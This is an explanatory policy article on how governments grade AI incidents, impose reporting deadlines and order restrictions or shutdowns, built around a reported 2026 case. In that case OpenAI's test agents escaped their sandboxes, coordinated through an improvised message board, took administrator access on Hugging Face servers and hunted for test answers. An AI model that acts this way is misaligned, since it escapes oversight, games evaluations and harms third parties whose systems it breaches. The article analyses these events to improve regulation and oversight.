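# How governments can match their response to the severity of an AI incident: reporting duties, graded powers and shutdown orders

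## What an AI incident is and what a government can do about one

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system causes harm or a serious risk of it. For example, a chatbot might give a patient dangerous advice, or a group of programs might break into another company's servers. In response, a government can demand a report from the company behind the system, secure the records, restrict the system or order the company to switch it off. Much of the law behind these powers is new, some of it has not yet passed, and statutes differ on which events count as incidents.

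A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had one in July 2026. During a test, AI programs planted a tampered copy of trusted software in an internal store, where the company's other systems could have fetched and run it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had found no evidence that any of them did.

Incidents also differ by cause. In an accident, somebody makes a mistake and nobody intends the harm. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed such accidents in 2026, in which their AI programs had internet access by mistake during tests and hacked other companies. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. A gunman who planned an attack with a chatbot's help would be an example. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that Florida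 had opened a criminal inquiry into ChatGPT's possible part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside its operator's oversight and the operator cannot readily stop it. The best-documented example is the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, described below.

The categories overlap. Human error put the Anthropic and Meta programs on the internet, but nobody had asked them to attack anyone. Establishing the cause early still helps a government decide whom to approach. After an accident, a company may only need to correct a setting. Misuse calls for action against a user, and a system out of control has to be stopped before anyone decides who is to blame.

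### Who is involved and where a government can act

The developer is the company that trains a model, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. The operator is the organisation that runs an AI system as part of its own service, whether or not it trained the model. If a bank's customer assistant runs on an OpenAI model, the bank is the operator and OpenAI is the developer. OpenAI is also the operator of ChatGPT. Either may rent computers from a cloud or data-centre company, which often knows little about what its customers run.

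A regulator supervises companies under statutory powers. A minister may hold emergency powers that a regulator lacks. In the United States, a department can fill the minister's role, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it acted against Anthropic's models. A court can issue its own orders, and it hears companies' challenges to orders from regulators, ministers or departments.

These authorities can act at four places:

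- The model. A trained model consists of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds a copy can run it. A government can order a developer to lock the weights away, which works only as long as no copy has left the building.
- The service. An operator can close accounts, disable functions or take a product offline. The order reaches that operator and no other.
- The hardware. A data-centre company can stop the machines, even if the operator refuses to cooperate or nobody knows who the operator is.
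- The power supply. Cutting the electricity stops every machine on the site, including those of customers who have nothing to do with the incident.

An order that targets the hardware or the power supply depends less on the developer's cooperation than one that targets the model, but it does more damage to bystanders.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. The programs that broke into it in July 2026 were agents, which are software in which an AI model carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran the models without some of the safeguards its public models have. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the open internet.

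OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged messages through an internal software store, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. None of this improved their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also sold to the public, had a smaller part.

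The main intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700, citing California's court filing. OpenAI later established that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to OpenAI's own customers.

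Who knew of this, and when, matters for every reporting duty a legislature might write. The dates below come from the two companies' own accounts.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Trace a security alert to the test and the message board; advise that stopping the test is not required |
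| 5–7 July | OpenAI's security staff | Investigate an outage, find that agents had taken administrator rights, close the known gaps and restart the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announces a break-in by an AI agent system of unknown origin, which it has reported to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in touched OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Receives an alert about its own systems; begins stopping the test five and a half hours later |
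| 20 July | Both companies | Compare stolen credentials and find that they match |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Discloses publicly that its models were responsible |

For at least three days, Hugging Face was looking for its attacker while the developer of the attacking agents did not know they were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face could not say whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. A government would have faced the same problem. It could have gone to the provider of a commercial model, but with an open-weight model it would have had to find the machines running it.

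The two sides in the later litigation disagree about who discovered what. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had found the anomalous activity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. The technical report supports part of each version. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, but the company connected the alarm to Hugging Face only after the two companies had spoken. The report also acknowledges that earlier signals could have triggered an earlier response.

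The dates also bear on how to define loss of control. The agents plainly acted outside OpenAI's oversight, but it is less clear whether OpenAI could have readily stopped them. Its staff began shutting the test down the same day they understood what was happening. Before that, they had the means to stop it but didn't know they needed to. A definition based only on whether an off switch exists would exclude the worst incident of the year.

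OpenAI carried out the containment itself. On 20 July it blocked the test entirely and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version that was still running. OpenAI was cooperative and had full access to its own machines, but it still needed ten days to find every copy in use. Outside advisers helped it investigate from early in the response, and by 29 July METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was also examining how the models had behaved.

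### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit public interest law group, sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face before any state did. Lotz (2026) reported the suit on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group wants the court to prevent a repeat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. It relies on California's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses another's computer systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, under which a defendant who developed or used an AI system cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

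That second law removes an excuse, but it is much less clear whether it also helps to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and the facts are awkward for the plaintiff. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company can act knowingly without malice, but a court will have to decide what a company knows when its agents do something that none of its staff asked for. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

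California's lawsuit avoids this difficulty because the state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was under way. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, under a statute against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also argues that the company misled the public about its precautions.

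Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

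The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also seeks the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be far higher if each misled customer counted as a violation. Either way, the order to change practices matters more than the penalties, and it would come months after the event at the earliest.

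Other states have also demanded information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July 2026, but OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype. The difference matters because a legal duty that begins when a company releases a model would not have covered the one that did most of the damage. For that reason, Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

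### The steps of a response, and why they need grades

A lawsuit is a slow way to respond to something that unfolds over a weekend. A response designed in advance has six steps:

1. Grade. Someone judges how serious the event is, and that judgement determines which duties and powers apply. The legal test for each of them is its trigger.
2. Report. The company tells the authorities what it knows, by a deadline.
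3. Preserve evidence. The company keeps logs, model versions and other records unaltered, so that investigators can establish the cause.
4. Restrict. The government orders an intermediate measure, which limits or corrects the system without stopping it altogether. Cutting test agents off from the internet would be one.
5. Shut down. The government issues a shutdown order, a binding instruction to stop running a model, an AI system or a data centre. A statute may make this a last-resort power, available only when lesser measures are unavailable or would not work.
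6. Review. A court or parliament examines the order once it has taken effect.

In an emergency, restricting the system comes before preserving evidence. OpenAI's staff rightly began stopping the test on 19 July before they knew how serious the matter was. But where time allows, there is a reason to preserve evidence first. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store in early July, the rebuild cleared the agents' message board. Part of the record of how the agents came to cooperate would have been lost if the company had not kept the old system's storage.

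Without grades, a government would attach the same response to every incident. If that response were a written report within some number of days, it would probably be enough for a chatbot's bad answer. It would not have protected Hugging Face from the break-in, because the agents had finished with Hugging Face before a report would have been due. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that was when a restriction was needed.

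With a shutdown as the fixed response, OpenAI would have had to shut down more than 80 times if California's figure is right, in some cases perhaps over an agent that harmed no one. A company that expects a shutdown after every report has a strong reason to report less, and the state already accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. Broad restrictions also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines. A blanket ban that week on AI models with hacking skills might have removed that option too.

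Grading has a weakness too, because someone has to do it early and with little information. OpenAI is now drawing up severity levels for misbehaving models, with a set response for each. On 27 June, the on-call staff had to judge from an alert, a test and a message board. They let the test run, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

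## How incidents are graded by severity

Officials use a severity scale to assign an incident a level from early, incomplete facts, and the level determines who takes charge and which powers they can use. China's national emergency plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full, works this way for floods, fires and epidemics. If officials first judge an event to be "general", the lowest of four levels, the county commands the response. The city commands it at the next level up, and the province does at the top two. Officials often have to choose a level before anyone knows the cause, and a wrong choice puts the wrong people in charge.

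### What a scale can measure

The number of deaths is the hardest measure to dispute, but it is little help in the first hours, and it cannot separate a serious break-in from a trivial one if neither kills anybody. Measuring financial losses lets a regulator compare very different events in a single unit, but adding them up can take weeks and is usually done by the company that suffered or caused them. Disruption to essential services is quicker to establish. A power company, for example, knows within minutes that there is an outage and roughly how many households it affects.

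How widely an AI system has spread affects the severity of an incident, and software can spread quickly because copying it costs almost nothing. A faulty model in one hospital is a smaller problem than the same model in a thousand. Whether the harm can be undone can matter more than its size. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot recall model weights once strangers have downloaded them. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

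The remaining criterion is how much control has been lost, which depends on whether the operator can see what the system is doing, whether it can stop the system, and how many copies are running. Staff may know some of this before anyone can count the damage. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board but did not know what would come of it. However, loss of control is hard to quantify, and an operator that can no longer see what its system is doing may not realize this.

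Most of these measures can describe either harm that has happened or harm that might happen. A government that grades incidents by actual harm can check its facts and defend its decision in court, but it will act late. If it grades by potential harm, it can act in time but has to rely on forecasts, which companies will dispute and officials can abuse. The two approaches could grade the Hugging Face break-in very differently. The known damage was to servers, code and five datasets, but one of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

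Chinese regulators have already acted on threatened harm. In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing the risk to data. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails or core production data if it misunderstood an instruction.

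### AI in China's emergency plan

China issued its current National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler write that the plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. They call China the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis.

The plan mentions AI security only once, in a list of things that officials should monitor, together with the weather, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements. It then sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public-security events such as terrorism, and does not list AI under any of them. It does list cybersecurity and data security incidents under accidents, and the office of the central cyberspace authority coordinates the response to them.

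An AI incident would therefore probably enter the Chinese system as a cyber incident. Grundy and Sadler warn Australia against treating AI incidents this way. Australia's framework defines a cyber incident by its effect on the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these. Officials who treated it as a cyber incident would call in the wrong experts and follow the wrong playbook.

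The plan's general machinery is better suited to AI than its categories are. It contains separate four-step ratings for the event, the warning and the response:

- Officials grade the event by its social harm and its reach.
- If an event looks likely, they can issue a blue, yellow, orange or red warning, depending on its urgency, its likely course and the harm it might do.
- Once it is under way, they choose a response level and adjust it as the facts change.

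China's national emergency response plan covers threatened as well as actual harm. It applies to events that "cause or may cause serious social harm", as translated in Chinascope's *The CCP Published "National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents"*. After a warning, authorities may lawfully suspend business, production and transport where necessary, even if no incident has happened yet.

Two rules cover uncertain cases. Officials must immediately report any event that might reach one of the top two levels, whatever its current grade. They should also raise the response level without hesitation for events that are improbable but extreme. Both rules would help with an AI system whose behaviour nobody yet understands.

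The plan's rule for assigning command would help less. It gives command to the authorities where the event occurs, but an attack by agents in one province on servers in another has no single location. The plan then provides for joint command or for a common superior to take over, and someone has to arrange this while the attack continues.

### The levels and their thresholds

The plan leaves the detailed criteria to other documents. The closest one for AI is a guide for providers of generative AI services, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted in September 2025. The guide, which is not a statute, has four severity levels and ten categories of incident, including data leaks, cyberattacks and content security breaches. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the level depends on the importance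 of the AI services and data involved, the seriousness of business losses and the social harm.

Providers should report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately and handle the rest through routine reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. In the national plan, Level 1 is the most serious. If the committee (TC260) numbers its four levels the same way, providers must
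 immediately report incidents at every level except the least serious.

Importance and social harm are matters of judgement, so two honest people could grade the same event differently. China's rules for cyber incidents leave less room for disagreement because they set numerical thresholds. The rules took effect on 1 November 2025 (Mayer Brown, *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect*, 2025). The table gives the main thresholds, as described in Yang's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025). A prefecture is the tier of government between a county and a province.

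| What happened | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure fails completely | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
| Its main function stops | Over 30 minutes | Over 3 hours | 24 hours or more |
| People who lose transport or utilities | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share of the population affected | 30% of a prefecture | 50% of a prefecture | 50% of a province |
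| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Reposts of harmful content from official or major news sites | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |

An incident normally has to meet only one of a level's thresholds to be graded at that level. Each level also has an open-ended clause for other threats of similar gravity, and anything below the thresholds is a "general" incident.

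The cut-offs are policy choices, and the regulator changed several of them before the rules took effect. Under the final rules, an outage of critical infrastructure becomes major after one hour, down from two in an earlier draft, *网络安全事件分级指南*. An incident reaches the top level once it affects 50% of a province's people, up from 30% in the draft. None of the thresholds depends on whether anyone can still control the system that caused the damage.

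### The four phases, and a proposal for the first two

According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese emergency law divides a response into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for signs of one and issuing warnings, containing it and rescuing people, and rebuilding. TC260's guide adapts these phases for AI providers. A provider first sets up a response team, runs drills and writes measures for each category and level of incident. It then monitors its service, with automatic alerts. If an incident occurs, the provider assesses it, activates its plan, investigates, and tests the service as part of recovery. Afterwards it reviews its response.

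Zhang and colleagues consider the first two phases underdeveloped for catastrophes. An earlier version of their paper, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, proposed developing them through frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to specific safeguards if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous ability. The developer defines thresholds, such as a certain skill at cyberattacks or at helping to build weapons, and tests its models against them at set intervals. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards planned for it, which range from closer filtering of requests to a halt in deployment.

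Chinese law already requires providers of many public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Under a recommended national standard, providers should also keep documents on their training data and test for 31 risks, most of which are far from catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues would build on these rules by adding a frontier safety policy to the documents and tests for catastrophic risk to the assessment. They point to a February 2024 draft of the standard, under which providers were to watch for models that might replicate themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

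Grading a model by its capabilities before any incident lets regulators make the hardest judgement when they are under less pressure. A regulator who already knows that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks can treat its first escape as severe without waiting to count the damage.

Such policies have a mixed record, however. OpenAI's policy set thresholds for cybersecurity abilities, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face. The Chinese assessment happens before public release, so it would not have covered the internal model behind most of that activity. Voluntary policies are also easy to weaken or ignore. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues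 wrote.

They see this as a reason to write the policies into binding rules. They acknowledge that this would deal with broken promises but not with dangers that nobody thought to test for. Theirs is an academic proposal, and since they described Chinese policy, TC260 has published version 3.0 of its broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which Gabriel Wagner covered in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* in September 2026.

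### Grading the Hugging Face break-in

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company under the cyber rules, the break-in would have been a general incident, the lowest grade, unless the customer data or the direct losses raised it. The table has no row for the servers the agents broke into or the code they downloaded. The five customer datasets would have raised the grade if they exposed personal information on more than a million people or held what Chinese law calls important data. Direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) would also have raised it. A forensic investigation and a rebuild could cost that much, but the regulator would have to accept them as direct losses.

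OpenAI would have had even less to grade. The official reporting form is for the entity where the incident occurred, so it is a poor fit for a developer whose agents attack someone else. TC260's guide might not have applied either, because it covers AI services and OpenAI was running an internal test. If it did apply, the grade could have been higher than under the cyber rules, because the guide takes into account the importance of the service and many other companies rely on Hugging Face.

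The harm done by the break-in, however, falls far short of an AI catastrophe as Zhang and colleagues describe it. They suggest that a catastrophe is an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they liken this to California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. Most of what the Chinese cyber scale places at its top level would also fall short. A loss of 100 million yuan, about $14 million, is enough to make a cyber incident "particularly major", the top level, but it is a tiny fraction of the damage in the catastrophe test.

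The break-in ranks low on both tests, but a low result means something different on each. An extra million leaked records would have moved it up a level on the Chinese scale and created a duty to report, but would not have changed its result on the catastrophe test.

The results change again if the incident is graded by what it threatened. Zhang and colleagues describe one route to catastrophe in which an AI evades its creators' control and acquires resources on its own to replicate itself and amass power. The agents evaded control and acquired resources, including administrator accounts. They apparently did so to get test answers rather than power, but Hugging Face could not have known that on 16 July, when it did not know whose agents they were. A cautious official applying the national plan's rule on events that might grow would have reported the break-in at once, whatever its grade in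 the table.

### Where grading goes wrong

The facts needed to grade an incident can emerge very late. At first, the attack on Hugging Face appeared to involve one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). On 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in, METR's investigators reported that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Chinese cyber rules require a full analysis within 30 days of an incident, so that analysis could have missed the scale of the attack. The number of agents would not have changed the Chinese grade anyway, because the thresholds don't cover it or the loss of control, which was the most alarming part of the incident.

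Companies also grade their own incidents. The Chinese form has one field for the incident's initial level and another for the company's reasons. Self-grading is hard to avoid in the first hours, when nobody else has the facts, but it leaves the decision to the company, which has the most to lose from a high grade.

Outside checks help, but they have limits. For METR (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and looked much less at earlier incidents in training or at the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. On the day the report appeared, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports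 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. To check a company's grade, a regulator would need access at least as good as METR's, and much sooner.

An incident can also outgrow its first grade within hours. The agents turned a foothold on one server into far wider access in under 13 hours, and Chinese rules give an ordinary company four hours to report. If Hugging Face had noticed the agents at once and used all four hours, its first grade could have described a foothold on a single server and been out of date within another nine hours. One remedy is to grade an incident by what the system could reach next, which is close to the national plan's rule on events that might grow. But this would produce many false alarms. By California's count of OpenAI's losses of control, a strict reading of that rule could have produced 80 urgent reports, most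 of them about minor incidents, and officials who receive that many may stop reading them carefully.

A reporting threshold gives companies a reason to estimate an incident's severity below it. In China, companies must report only cyber incidents rated "relatively large" or higher, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). In the first few hours after a leak, a company could honestly estimate that it affects either 900,000 or 1.1 million people, but only the higher estimate would require a report on that ground. Yang notes that the official reporting platform has no option for general incidents, but suggests that cautious companies may wish to report them anyway until the regulator clarifies the rule.

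The Chinese rules use both penalties and leniency to encourage reporting. Delay or concealment that leads to major harm brings severe penalties, while a company that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported properly may escape punishment. These incentives are strongest when the harm is large enough to be noticed, and they do little to encourage companies to report near misses. For example, OpenAI's agents planted tampered software in the company's internal store, but no system is known to have run it, and the incident would not meet any threshold in the table.

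## Duties to report incidents

China's rules require a company to report a cyber incident once the damage passes a set threshold. American and European AI laws instead describe kinds of harm, but they too usually don't cover an AI system that escapes and hurts nobody. In the United States, reporting duties come from the states, because no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

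### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. So a bank that runs its customer assistant on another company's model does not have to report incidents. The victim of a break-in does not have to report it either, although any member of the public may file a report.

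Developers must report a "critical safety incident". The definition is almost identical in the three states, and the text of SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage.
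- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Deception is the only one of these that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed, so it is the closest thing to a near-miss rule in the three laws, though a narrow one. The Hugging Face break-in killed and injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as deception. The exception for tests probably would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether an improvised message board was a deceptive technique, and whether agents looking for test answers had made a catastrophe more likely. A careful lawyer could answer no to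 both questions. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

The duty applies whether or not a model has been released. The reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law therefore covers OpenAI's unreleased research model, provided it passed the computing threshold. The break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty because of the harm test.

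California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more widely in its whistleblower protections than in its reporting duty. Only the wider definition includes a theft of model weights that damages property but harms no one physically.

Reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The starting point may matter more than the length, because a company in California could argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation ends,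 which might be weeks after its engineers first suspected one.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Developers file short reports that give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and they can amend these reports later. None of the three laws requires developers to state whether the system is still running or whether anyone can stop it. An official choosing between a restriction and a shutdown would most need this information. New York's regulator could require it without new legislation, because it can add reporting requirements through its own rules.

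Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. In all three states, the public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, but officials can share them with other parts of government. Each state will publish a yearly summary without company names.

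All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a fine for failing to do so. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine therefore cannot exceed 0.2% of the company's annual revenue.

A company active in all three states must also report three times. Each law allows officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but none allows them to accept a report made to another state.

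### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55, which is in force, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Serious incidents include a single death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property damage does not have to reach a billion dollars to count.

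The Act sets no number of days for these reports, but the voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report can be incomplete. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger deterrent than the American fines.

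Lawyers can argue over whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no death, injury or infrastructure failure, and arguably no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The limit falls to ten days for a death and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

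That duty will probably have no practical effect before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives two new dates: 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see who would have to report, even though Article 73 is in a different chapter and its own start date arguably did not change.

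Systems already on the market before the new date may stay exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules apply to them only if their provider substantially modifies them. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the AI Office now supervises the system and will receive its incident reports. A small firm that builds a high-risk recruitment tool on OpenAI's model would still report to a national authority.

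### Britain's two-stage reports

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require two reports instead of one. It covers operators of essential services, data centres, certain digital services and outside IT contractors. According to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025), an organisation would notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, giving only its name, the service affected and brief details. Within 72 hours it would send a full report on the incident's timing, nature and likely impact, as far as it knew them.

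The short first notice is meant to let the authorities offer help while the incident is still going on. Under the existing rules, an organisation has 72 hours to tell its regulator, and the national centre hears only after that. The organisation also does not have to report that a hacker has gained control of part of its network if the hacker has not yet disrupted the service. The Bill would make such an intrusion reportable if it was likely to have a significant impact.

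Data centres would have a stricter duty. They would have to report to Ofcom, the communications regulator, any incident that "could have had" a significant impact, so the duty would cover near misses. That wording may be removed, as the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Neville-Jones to delete it. She also proposes narrowing the general definition of an incident from events "capable of having" an adverse effect to events likely to have one.

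It is also unclear whether the Bill covers AI developers. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service includes chatbots and large language models. If it doesn't, OpenAI could have a duty to report only through another role, such as running a data centre in Britain. Baroness Morgan of Cotes wants regulators to be able to personally fine senior executives whose neglect leads to a failure to report.

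Individual members made these proposals in August 2026, when the Bill was before the House of Lords. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), the government then made its own change, widening the data that organisations must consider when deciding whether to report. Even after the Bill becomes law, the reporting duties will start only when ministers make further regulations, which will also define a "significant" impact.

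### The deadlines, and an example

| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Law; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Law; applies from 1 January 2027 |
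| All three states, if a critical safety incident puts life at imminent risk | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery of the risk | As above |
| EU, Article 55 | AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU, code of practice | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
| EU, Article 73 | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | High-risk rules delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
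| Britain, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Bill; needs further regulations |

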